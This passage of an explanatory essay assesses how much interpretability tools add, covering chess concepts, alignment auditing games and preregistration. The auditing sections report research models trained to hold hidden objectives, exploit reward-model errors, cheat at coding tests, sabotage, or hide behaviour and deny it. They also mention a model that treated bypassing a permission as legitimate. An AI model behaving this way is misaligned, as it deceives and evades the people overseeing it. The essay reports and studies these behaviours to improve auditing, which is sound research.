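|---|---|
| The first puzzles again, without solutions | The value of AlphaZero's lines over practice |
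| AlphaZero's lines from other positions where its two versions disagree | The value of the concept vectors |
| An ordinary strong engine's lines, on hard positions chosen by a coach | The value of the whole method over normal training |

The last group represents the best alternative for most grandmasters, who already prepare with engines, and it could well do nearly as well. People have learned from strong programs for years without concept vectors. The preprint cites *Game Changer*, a book that describes habits of AlphaZero found by studying its games, such as its tendency to advance pawns at the edge of the board. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that human Go players improved after seeing the creative moves of superhuman programs.

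*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) shows how such a comparison can work. Participants passed strategies down through several generations of players. Some groups started with an AI strategy, while others had only human predecessors. The researchers predicted that the AI groups would score higher and describe the AI's counterintuitive strategy more often in writing. The second measure would help in the chess study, which also collected written reasoning. If players had learned a concept, and not just to distrust natural moves, readers who didn't know which phase each comment came from should find the concept more often in comments from later phases.

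In 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher who has often criticised interpretability for producing few practical benefits, judged the study perhaps the most impressive interpretability research to date, because the method helped experts play better in a way that may have been hard to achieve otherwise. The recorded failures suggest that the players could not already find the moves, but do not show whether an hour with an ordinary engine would have helped as much.

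### Later work on chess concepts

AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but Leela Chess Zero is an open reimplementation. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the idea of contrasting good and bad lines to Leela, this time with an SAE whose training encourages features that differ between the two lines. The researchers sorted the resulting strategic concepts into a taxonomy. Because anyone can run Leela, another team could build puzzles from such features and add the missing comparison groups.

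*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard chess. It examines a network other than AlphaZero, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. AlphaZero may be more robust, but the result is a reason to test whether a concept still holds outside the openings a network trained on.

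*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scores an explanation of a move by whether the motifs it describes carry over to new positions. Language models did poorly when simply asked for explanations, often relying on surface details of the board. The paper's method, BinProp, nearly tripled the average score by having the same models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not in the other. BinProp contrasts lines of play much as Schut and colleagues did, but describes the difference in words. It would be a natural comparison in a test of what concept vectors add, since a player can read its explanations directly.

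### Running the test where no engine keeps score

Chess suits this kind of test unusually well. Centuries of recorded games show fairly well what humans know, ratings measure skill, and engines can judge almost any move within minutes. Schut and colleagues could score grandmasters by their agreement with AlphaZero because its playing strength is an independent reason to trust its moves. An SAE feature in biology has no comparable track record. If researchers taught doctors a feature and then scored them by agreement with it, the doctors' scores could rise even if the feature was wrong.

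*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two ways to measure whether a person has learned a machine's concept. When researchers can query the concept, they can ask the person to predict whether it applies to new examples. When they can't, they have to measure task performance, such as whether a chess player's rating rises. Task performance is usually better evidence for a discovery claim, because someone can learn to recognise a useless concept perfectly.

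Other fields therefore need outcomes from a source other than the tool. In the council example, that source is the record of replies. Researchers could show experienced council staff pairs of letters, one answered and one ignored, and ask which got the reply. The staff would then read about the deadline pattern and judge new pairs, while a comparison group would spend the same time reading answered and ignored letters without being told of any pattern. For butterflies, specialists could identify specimens whose species a genetic test had already established, before and after learning an unfamiliar wing trait.

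For a claim about a model's internals, the outcome can be the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. Before seeing any attribution graphs, interpretability researchers could predict how a poem's last word changes when someone suppresses a particular feature at the line break. After studying the graphs, they could make predictions about other poems, then run the interventions and score both sets. For a blood marker, the outcome would be later diagnoses, which could take years. Experts may read about the marker in the meantime, so researchers would need to record the experts' first answers before announcing the finding.

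## Model audits run with and without interpretability tools

Researchers can also test a tool on a fact they have planted. In an auditing game, they train a language model to have a hidden goal or habit and not to admit it, then give the model to investigators who don't know what was planted. This avoids several of the difficulties in the earlier cases. The answer is on record before the search starts, so findings can be checked against it. The investigators don't know the answer, so hindsight cannot make it look obvious to them. The organisers can also give a tool to only some of the investigators and measure its counterfactual credit as the difference in success rates between those with the tool and those without it. The rediscovery test on butterfly wings also had known answers, but the expert who judged the features knew them.

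### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Developers train a chat model to give answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Marks and colleagues taught a model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including things that had never been rewarded. For example, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), it recommended bottled water too often, even to someone packing for Switzerland.

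Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful techniques included SAE features, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data.

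This result is very weak evidence about the value of internal access. If access made no difference and one team failed for some other reason, such as a bad first guess, that team would still be the one without access one time in four. Even if two teams had access and two did not, and only the two with access succeeded, that split would come up by chance one time in six. No outcome with four teams could have met the usual 5% significance threshold.

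Adding more teams with the same two kinds of access would not isolate the SAE's contribution, because the successful teams received the weights and the training data together. The training data included documents about reward models' errors, so a team that searched them well would find something close to the answer. Crediting the SAE would require a comparison with teams that had the training data but not the weights.

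It would also need about 170 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, a gap as large as the one in the invented council example (60% against 45%). Human auditors vary in skill and can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results.

### Agents in place of teams

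Language-model agents can play the same game repeatedly without remembering it. Anthropic's investigator agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, won the game in 13% of runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The increase came from more attempts, with no new tool. If four independent agents each have a 13% chance of winning, at least one succeeds 43% of the time, though someone still has to recognise the right answer. A fair comparison of agents with and without a tool therefore has to give both the same number of attempts.

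Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. It also warns that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, and that they sometimes fail in ways people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test by planting 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

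With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which reached 52–58%, used no access to the target's internals. Each had a helper model write many varied prompts, sampled the target on them in an unusual way, such as making it continue plain text or write the user's side of the conversation, and returned all the results to the agent. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. One tool that changed activations to make the target more honest lowered success to 22.3%, because the altered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have and the agents pursued those claims.

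SAEs did much better on a version of the model that is sceptical about AI regulation, where the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But two tools without internal access succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. The SAE's credit is therefore 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44 relative to chat alone, but 0.50 − 0.94 = −0.44 relative to the best alternative.

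Even the first figure is probably too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case to illustrate how a tool can help, and the model was one of the 12 on which they had tuned their tools. The 896 runs per set of tools are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 14 behaviours and mostly repeat the same few situations.

They also found that an agent can have the right evidence and still fail. One model cheats at programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The comparison therefore measures the tool and its user together, and a better agent, or a person, might learn more from the same features.

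### Audits in which internal access helped

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender. A small language model then had to guess the secret. SAE features consistently improved its guesses, as did the logit lens, which reads activations from a middle layer as if they were about to produce the next word. The most effective technique was to begin the trained model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it finish, which required no internal access.

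Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a far larger advantage. They compared the activations of 33 finetuned models with those of the original models on the first few words of unrelated web text. An agent that saw these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the finetuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

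Much of this advantage seems to come from how researchers plant secrets. When every training example concerns cake recipes, the model's activations shift towards baking even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues suspect this is a form of overfitting, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed it. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. Cywiński and colleagues accounted for the problem by adding ten times as many unrelated examples to their two smaller training sets, and their internal tools still helped, so the advantage isn't always an artefact.

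A fair test compares an interpretability tool with a good alternative that has equal resources. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that a tool can appear to help simply because nobody asked the model the right question. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules. A third learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

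When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as every internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3–5 percentage points, while SAEs gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues think that gradients show which facts drive the decision, whereas most other tools mainly show which facts are present in the input. For example, an SAE can show that a car is red without showing whether its colour affects the decision.

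They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, $D$ is the set of observed decisions, $V$ is the model's own explanation, $W$ is the tool's output, and $Y$ is the decision to be predicted on a new input $X$. The term $I$ measures how much $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has $X$, $D$ and $V$. If a tool only repeats what the decisions and the explanation reveal, $I$ is zero and the tool adds nothing. The limit can be far above what anyone achieves, since real predictors often fail to use the information they have, as the agents did with the programming features.

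### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, replaced planted secrets with odd things that models already do. Their method, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. **Sample.** A model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
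3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a function named `randomNum(max, min)`. With arguments 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. Showing the function without the surrounding code made almost no difference. Experiments, and not just plausibility, therefore support the explanation that Gemma relied on the names and ignored the arithmetic.

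Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". True claims came from edits that had moved the rate by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that had moved it by at most 15. The false claims are reasonable guesses, because the agent had chosen to test each edit. A model that wasn't shown the results described the edits, so the wording couldn't reveal which claims were true.

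A predictor agent then read the original conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. One version had only the conversation. The others could also query the model's activations up to five times with one tool, either an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. The activation oracle answers questions about them, and the natural-language autoencoder writes a free description. These are the AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma, meaning the chances of ranking a true claim above a false one:

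| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Changing the number of queries or the amount of text examined made no difference. For Opus, the change in AUC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. The result held for a second target model, a model that reasons before it answers, and the full set of claims before quality filters. This finding is also more credible because some of the researchers had helped build two of the tools that failed.

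The tools sometimes helped and sometimes misled, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled. In one case, a predictor learned from activation descriptions that Gemma had memorised an explanation of a piece of code, and it corrected its estimate. In another, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user never mentioned, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter.

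Karvonen and colleagues attribute the failure to what the descriptions leave out. The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already read these. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link between them for only 3 of 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. Like Pando's tools that show which facts are present, the autoencoder described what the activations contained but not which contents mattered.

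In the paper's accompanying blog post, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence, though they still think the tools are valuable. Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, for instance to argue that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. Most of those case studies have no comparison reader who sees only the transcript, so it is unclear how much the tool added.

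They also name several limits. The behaviours are mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and tools may work better on more sophisticated ones, such as hiding evidence from a grader. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because that would come close to running the experiment itself, so the study doesn't test interventions like those on Claude's rhymes. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some results may be unpredictable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes more broadly that current tools give interpretability agents no clear gains. That is too broad, since agents did gain on some planted secrets, but the best evidence so far supports it for natural behaviour.

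### Whether the tool was needed to suggest the cause

Each CHIVE claim names a possible cause, and the predictor only has to judge it. Peng and colleagues would expect an SAE to do badly at this, since they recommend SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has named. Karvonen and colleagues anticipate the objection. They took four published cases in which researchers had used the natural-language autoencoder to suggest why a model behaved as it did, and described each behaviour without its cause. Two models then gave their five best guesses, ten times each. These are the numbers of attempts in which the published cause appeared:

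| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong output | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Keeps repeating an answer that its own reasoning contradicts | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers caused the first behaviour. Both models often proposed this explanation without access to activations.

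The experiment is close to the test missing from the earlier sections, but it has weaknesses. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the wording may have hinted at them. They chose models whose training ended before the autoencoder was published, but that doesn't rule out prior knowledge in the third case, because Anthropic had announced in March 2025 that Claude plans its rhymes. Opus 4.5 may have learned about the rabbit from the press. It might also be a better guesser, although it did worse on two of the other cases.

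Karvonen and colleagues also expect that a leading model can nearly always reach an approximately correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, how much credit the SAE deserves depends on what it costs to check a guess. Each of their agent's investigations ran 10 to 15 experiments and cost about $0.96 in model fees, or less than ten cents per experiment. At that rate, checking 100 guesses would cost less than $10, plus the cost of running the model under study. A tool that reduces 100 guesses to five saves little when editing a prompt is enough to test each one. It could save much more when every test requires a new intervention inside the model, as with planning in rhymes.

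### Finding a fault and removing it

Marks, who supervised the CHIVE study, had drawn a related distinction about one of his earlier experiments, which used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled by profession. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on a sample in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could rely on gender. They then switched off the SAE features that seemed to concern gender, which made the classifier rely more on profession.

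Marks was impressed that the researchers, once they knew about the spurious correlation, could remove it without any biographies that separated gender from profession. He wrote that the impressive part wasn't that interpretability helps discover such a correlation, adding "I'm not sure that it is". Anyone who looked at the training sample would have suspected gender, so the SAE deserves almost no credit for the discovery. Its credit for the removal depends on a comparison between groups that all know gender is the problem and have to remove it without such biographies.

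Marks acknowledged that simply deleting certain words from the text does well on this task, which made the task easier than he had expected. He still thinks the interpretability approach could work where deleting words fails. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would come up much in practice, because a team willing to spend that much effort on interpretability could usually collect the missing data instead.

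Auditing games measure only how often investigators find a fault. An SAE that never helped anyone win an auditing game could still be the best way to remove a fault that investigators found by chatting with the model. A laboratory that judged SAEs by audits alone would miss this.

### What planted secrets miss

People plant only secrets they can imagine. Sheshadri and colleagues' agents reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through ordinary chat, presumably because these are familiar worries about chatbots. An auditor that has read the same safety research as the people who planted the secret starts with similar guesses. Tests with planted secrets may therefore understate the value of tools that are good at suggesting things nobody has thought of.

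In other ways, planting a secret makes it easier to find. A narrowly trained model often has an active concept unrelated to the prompt, and the investigator only has to notice the anomaly. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why activation tools helped on planted secrets but failed on natural behaviour, where the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt.

Training against confession has the opposite effect. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat on the hardest quarter of Sheshadri and colleagues' models, which learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. A fault that emerged by accident would probably not come with such training, though a model that deliberately hid its aims might be just as hard to audit. Nobody knows which kind of model with a planted fault is closest to future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many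 kinds.

CHIVE's natural behaviours are also a selected sample. The main test included only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of answers and had a concrete cause that a prompt edit could isolate. Filtering for these criteria and balancing the true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims about Gemma to the 1,294 in the table. The criteria exclude most rare and diffuse faults, which an auditor would most want help with.

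Investigators looking for planted secrets also get no credit for anything else they find. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent that reported a real but unplanted quirk failed unless another of its guesses matched the planted one. Organisers could check unplanted findings with edited prompts, as CHIVE does, and count the confirmed ones separately for investigators with and without the tool.

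They could also include models with nothing planted in them, to measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this in testing Anthropic's own auditing methods, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior, and the result doesn't separate the contributions of the person, the agent and their methods. Repeating the audit with the same five models and fresh auditors, half of them without interpretability tools, would show how much those tools contributed to the correct verdicts and how many false alarms they caused.

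## Preregistering interpretability experiments

The organisers of an auditing game write down the answer before anyone starts looking, but a team searching real data doesn't know the answer in advance. For example, a team studying a council's replies to letters can't preregister that the council answers letters with deadlines in them, because nobody has thought of deadlines yet.

The team can still write down how it will search. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who defends preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. When Socart objects that people who explore a model can't foresee what they will find, Zeny answers that they could define the search space in advance. With an SAE, that means fixing how the team ranks features, how many it inspects, when it stops, what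 test each candidate has to pass, and which data it holds out for that test.

### A registration for the council letters

Suppose the council team wrote the following on 1 March, before opening the file of replies. The right-hand column is commentary.

| Item | What the team writes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What separates the letters that got a reply from those that did not? | Rewording the question to fit the finding |
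| Data | 6,000 random letters for the search. The council's archivist keeps the reply records of the other 4,000. | Testing a pattern on the letters that suggested it |
| Search | One public SAE at one named layer, with features ranked by how much their average differs between answered and ignored letters | Trying layers and SAEs until one gives a good story |
| Number inspected | The top 20 features, with one label each from a named language model and an attached prompt | Reading 200 labels and reporting the best |
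| Baseline arm | The same language model, without the SAE, proposes 20 properties from the same 6,000 letters | Crediting the SAE with what prompting finds |
| Stopping rule | Each arm stops at 20 properties or 40 hours. The archivist releases the reply records once. | Searching one more layer after a disappointing result |
| Test | Another model marks the 4,000 letters for each property. Reply rates must differ with p < 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. | Counting flukes as findings |
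| Unscoreable | Fewer than 100 letters have the property, or the marks disagree with a person's on more than 20 of 100 letters. | Deciding afterwards that a failed test didn't count |
| Report | All 40 results. Anything else is exploratory. | Publishing only the attractive ones |

This document does not contain the word "deadline". The word first appears in the team's list of 40 properties, which the team closes on a second date and sends to the archivist in exchange for the reply records. Next to each property, the team can add its explanation, a rival explanation, and the letters that would distinguish between them. For deadlines, those letters are the permit applications, which the council must answer by law.

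The team can also check beforehand whether its test is likely to detect a real difference. If a tenth of the 4,000 letters have a property and the council answers about half of all letters, the reply rates for letters with and without the property have to differ by about 8.5 percentage points to pass. A true difference of 12 points would pass about nine times in ten, but one of 6 points would usually be missed.

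The search among thousands of features stays exploratory, and the test of the 40 properties is confirmatory. The plan removes most researcher degrees of freedom. The drawback is that the 21st feature might have been the interesting one. The team may still look at it, but has to report any findings as exploratory.

### Two philosophers and their objections

Søgaard and colleagues were responding to a 2021 proposal by van Miltenburg and colleagues that language researchers preregister their studies and have reviewers approve the plans. Most of the dialogue is about two fears.

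The first fear is that preregistration favours safe, confirmatory work. Socart's example is a study of a multilingual model, which found that knowledge transfers between languages, even those with different scripts, and transfers best between languages with similar grammar. The researchers could hardly have known in advance that grammar would matter more than, for example, shared ancestry. Socart argues that if reviewers treat registration as a badge of honour, supervisors will steer their students towards hypotheses that are likely to succeed. Zeny replies that researchers would not need to register exploratory work, and adds, "I, for one, would welcome this kind of bias."

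The objection that researchers can't preregister a discovery they don't expect is serious for SAEs, whose strongest defence is that they lead researchers to ideas nobody had. Registering the search procedure answers much of this objection, because the team doesn't have to guess the finding. It helps less with open-ended work, in which a researcher follows one odd feature somewhere unexpected and registration would add little until there is something to test.

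The other fear is that researchers will game preregistration. Socart imagines the physician Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with head wounds. Hippocrates suspects that the heart is the seat of compassion and the brain the seat of reason. He examines his patients, sees that the evidence supports only the second idea, and preregisters only that one. His registration describes something he has already seen and omits the idea that failed. Zeny suggests registering before collecting any data. Socart answers that few language papers collect new data, so each dataset would support only one registered study.

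Interpretability researchers can often get fresh data more easily, by writing new prompts or training another model from a different seed. But new prompts don't help much if a team has spent months studying the same public model and already knows how it behaves.

Socart also worries that people will defend a prediction harder once they have publicly committed to it, and that a group could register an idea merely to claim it, which discourages others from pursuing it. Claiming ideas this way would also hide independent discoveries, as publication already does.

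In a dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, Socart defends a researcher who finds that her favourite method loses to another and publishes the winner as though she had predicted it. Socart thinks she does less harm than a colleague with the same favourite who keeps adding datasets until it wins. Zeny would let the first researcher relabel her study as exploratory, and Søgaard and colleagues agree. They would require preregistration only where a false finding could do serious harm, as in legal or medical systems, because language researchers share their work openly and correct most mistakes quickly.

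That is a reasonable policy for headline clicks, but it would still cover a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The argument about quick correction also depends on outsiders being able to repeat the work, and they can't repeat interventions on a commercial model such as Claude.

### A prediction about feature planes that came out backwards

By 2026, several interpretability researchers were preregistering their experiments, though usually to test a specific hypothesis rather than to search for one. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) tested a hypothesis about the geometry of Gemma 2 2B's activation space. An arrow carried around a closed loop on a globe, without being turned, ends up pointing in a new direction. Mathematicians call this effect holonomy, and the angle between the old and new directions shows how curved the surface inside the loop is. Richards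 carried reference directions around tiny loops in the activation space and measured how far they rotated per unit of area, as seen by the next layer.

Richards predicted more rotation in planes spanned by two SAE features that were active on the current text than in planes that paired an active feature with an inactive one. If active features mark meaningful directions, holonomy might show where in the model meaning is concentrated. The plan fixed 390 text passages, a sample chosen to detect a 25% difference nine times in ten, and four possible verdicts:

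- **corroborated**, if the whole 95% interval lies above a 25% increase;
- **falsified**, if the whole interval lies below it;
- **inconclusive**, if the interval includes it;
- **undefined**, if the planned comparison is impossible.

The planes with two active features had about 26% less holonomy (interval 14% to 36%). Without the registration, a researcher could easily have published this result as support for a different theory, that meaningful regions are smoother. Richards instead reported that the prediction had failed and left the cause open.

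The verdict "falsified" covers both a reversed effect and no effect. A secondary prediction, that holonomy rises with the size of the activation within the plane, was also "falsified", although its interval ran from 20% less to 4% more. If Richards had registered a prediction of *less* holonomy under the mirror image of the same rule, the result would have been inconclusive, because the opposite of a 25% increase is a 20% decrease, and the interval of 14% to 36% less includes that value. The reversal is a good hypothesis for a new study, and Richards proposes one to separate the possible causes.

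Richards also reports what changed during the study. The first plan estimated the variance at the wrong place in the model, so Richards corrected it with pilot data set aside for planning and froze the plan again. One planned check was impossible because it required estimating how 2,304 numbers vary together from only 390 examples, so Richards used the plan's fallback. In an analysis marked as added after the freeze, Richards found that distortions in the measuring procedure accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between the two kinds of plane. These distortions may explain much of the result.

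### Forty-two predictions about a forgotten rule

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied how a small language model can learn a rule and then lose it during ordinary training. The model learned to prefer "she" to "he" after "Sue cried because", and by training step 925 it was right on 94% of test items. By step 3,500 a general preference for "he" had overridden the rule and the model was almost always wrong, although the training text still contained examples of the rule.

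They committed their predictions, thresholds and scoring programs to version control before reading the results that each one governed. Their ledger contains 42 predictions, grouped here by subject:

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules survive in which training text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking rules by the evidence for them | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing the evidence for a rule | 6 | 2 | 2 |
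| Putting the evidence back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| How the model's internal preference changes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Public models from other laboratories | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| An early pilot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **12** | **8** |

The most interesting row is about putting evidence back. Changing "she" to "he" after girls' names in the training text destroyed the rule, and the more examples Li and Sreedhar changed, the worse the model did. They predicted that adding enough examples of the rule to a text in which the model normally loses it would restore it. It didn't, at any dose in any of three training runs. The failure of this prediction became the main finding of the paper, whose subtitle refers to "asymmetric control" over which rules survive. Li and Sreedhar's expectation is on record, unlike that of the team that found rhyme planning in Claude.

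Researchers could use the "unscoreable" category to excuse bad results, so they have to set the rules for using it in advance. Under Li and Sreedhar's two rules, a prediction is unscoreable if the measuring instrument fails a check or if editing the text damages unrelated abilities. In one removal experiment, the edit harmed the model's choice between "a" and "an" in two of three runs, so they voided the verdict, although the prediction would have counted as correct. They also recorded a failure for a prediction about public models that missed by 0.008.

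The preregistration still left Li and Sreedhar some freedom. They predicted that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise", but chose a tolerance of 0.05 only when scoring that prediction. They logged the choice before computing the verdict, and the affected scores were all between 0.98 and 1.00, so almost any tolerance would have led to the same verdict.

They also trained a set of models from new seeds and say they have never looked at the results. They will use these models to test two further predictions, which will be scored once. After both of their rankings by evidence failed, a simpler way of counting seemed to fit, but they left it to be tested on these models instead of presenting it as a success.

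### Scoring labels without reading them

Readers of a discovery claim often rely on a score for the feature's label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a fault in how researchers build the test items for these scores. In fuzzing, a common test, a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a label, as in the study of random networks. Neuronpedia stores many of these tests. For an SAE on the small model GPT-2, it had cut most passages where the feature was active to 17 tokens around the token with the strongest activation, so that token was the ninth in 91.3% of them.

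Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. On 500 random features, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) was 0.979. The language models that had read the labels scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from what seems to be the right version of the code. If the marks on inactive passages were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be clear. A second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

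This shows that a high score can come from the construction of the test. Chen also tested whether such scores rank features wrongly, using a criterion registered in advance. A commercial model called Jev scored 49 labels on Neuronpedia's passages and again on clean passages, which were cut at random points. Chen would report "harm" if the Neuronpedia scores followed the rule based on position more closely than they followed the clean scores. Their correlation was 0.51 with the position rule and 0.73 with the clean scores, so Chen reports that the test did not show harm to the ranking.

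The opposite verdict would have made a more striking paper about a flaw in a popular method, so the registration probably kept the claim modest. The test was also rather insensitive. When Chen later tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it indicated harm only once position made up about 60% of the mixture. Chen marks this check as post hoc, along with the finding that Jev scored 44 of the 49 labels higher on the Neuronpedia passages than on the clean ones.

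### Registered tests that were too easy or did not work

A preregistered threshold can still be easy to meet. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical tests for a complete explanation of a tiny transformer. McCann notes that three of them passed automatically on the trained model because the explanation was built from that model's own weights. The fourth, the only demanding one, failed at 1.74 times its threshold. The tests were informative on copies trained from other seeds, where they failed. Counting the automatic passes would make the record of preregistered results look much better than it should.

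A registered test can also be wrong for its purpose. One of Chen's registered criteria used blank labels to check whether a small scoring network relied on shortcuts. The network's score fell to 12% of the original, but this was weak evidence that it needed the labels, because it had never seen a blank label in training and was likely to do worse anyway. The same network trained from the start without labels reached 83% of the full score, which suggests that it hardly needed them.

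Trying a test on cases with known answers catches some of these problems. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) investigated whether a model computes an intermediate number internally or only carries copies of the inputs. Merin's first test failed to detect the number at a point where the model was about to write it. Merin designed a replacement and froze it before trying it on two new cases, both of which it passed. One planned model scored 0.78 on the arithmetic, below the required 0.80, and Merin substituted another after seeing this result. The paper reports the substitution, so readers can judge whether it matters. The change seems harmless, because the accuracy check measured the model's arithmetic and Merin had already frozen the test.

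### What a reader can check

A preregistration usually means an entry on a public platform that records the date. Richards and Li and Sreedhar keep theirs in public code repositories, and Zhu (2026) does too. Zhu's *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* studies language models made by adding together separately trained skills, and reports 81 predictions in a released log. Chen promises to release the registrations when the paper is published, so for now readers have only the paper's account of them.

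| Kind of record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| File released with the paper | What the author says the plan was |
| Repository published after the experiment | The same, plus the order of changes as the author presents it |
| Repository published before the experiment | The date too, if somebody outside saved a copy |
| Entry in an independent registry | The date, the wording, and the existence of registered studies that never appeared |

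Git, the usual version-control program, takes the date of a change from the author's computer, and an author can rewrite a private history before publishing it. Each version contains a fingerprint of the one before, so once other people have copies, it is hard to change the history unnoticed. Richards also deposited the record in the research archive Zenodo, which gives it a date and a permanent identifier. But the deposit includes the measurements, so its date can't show that the plan came before them.

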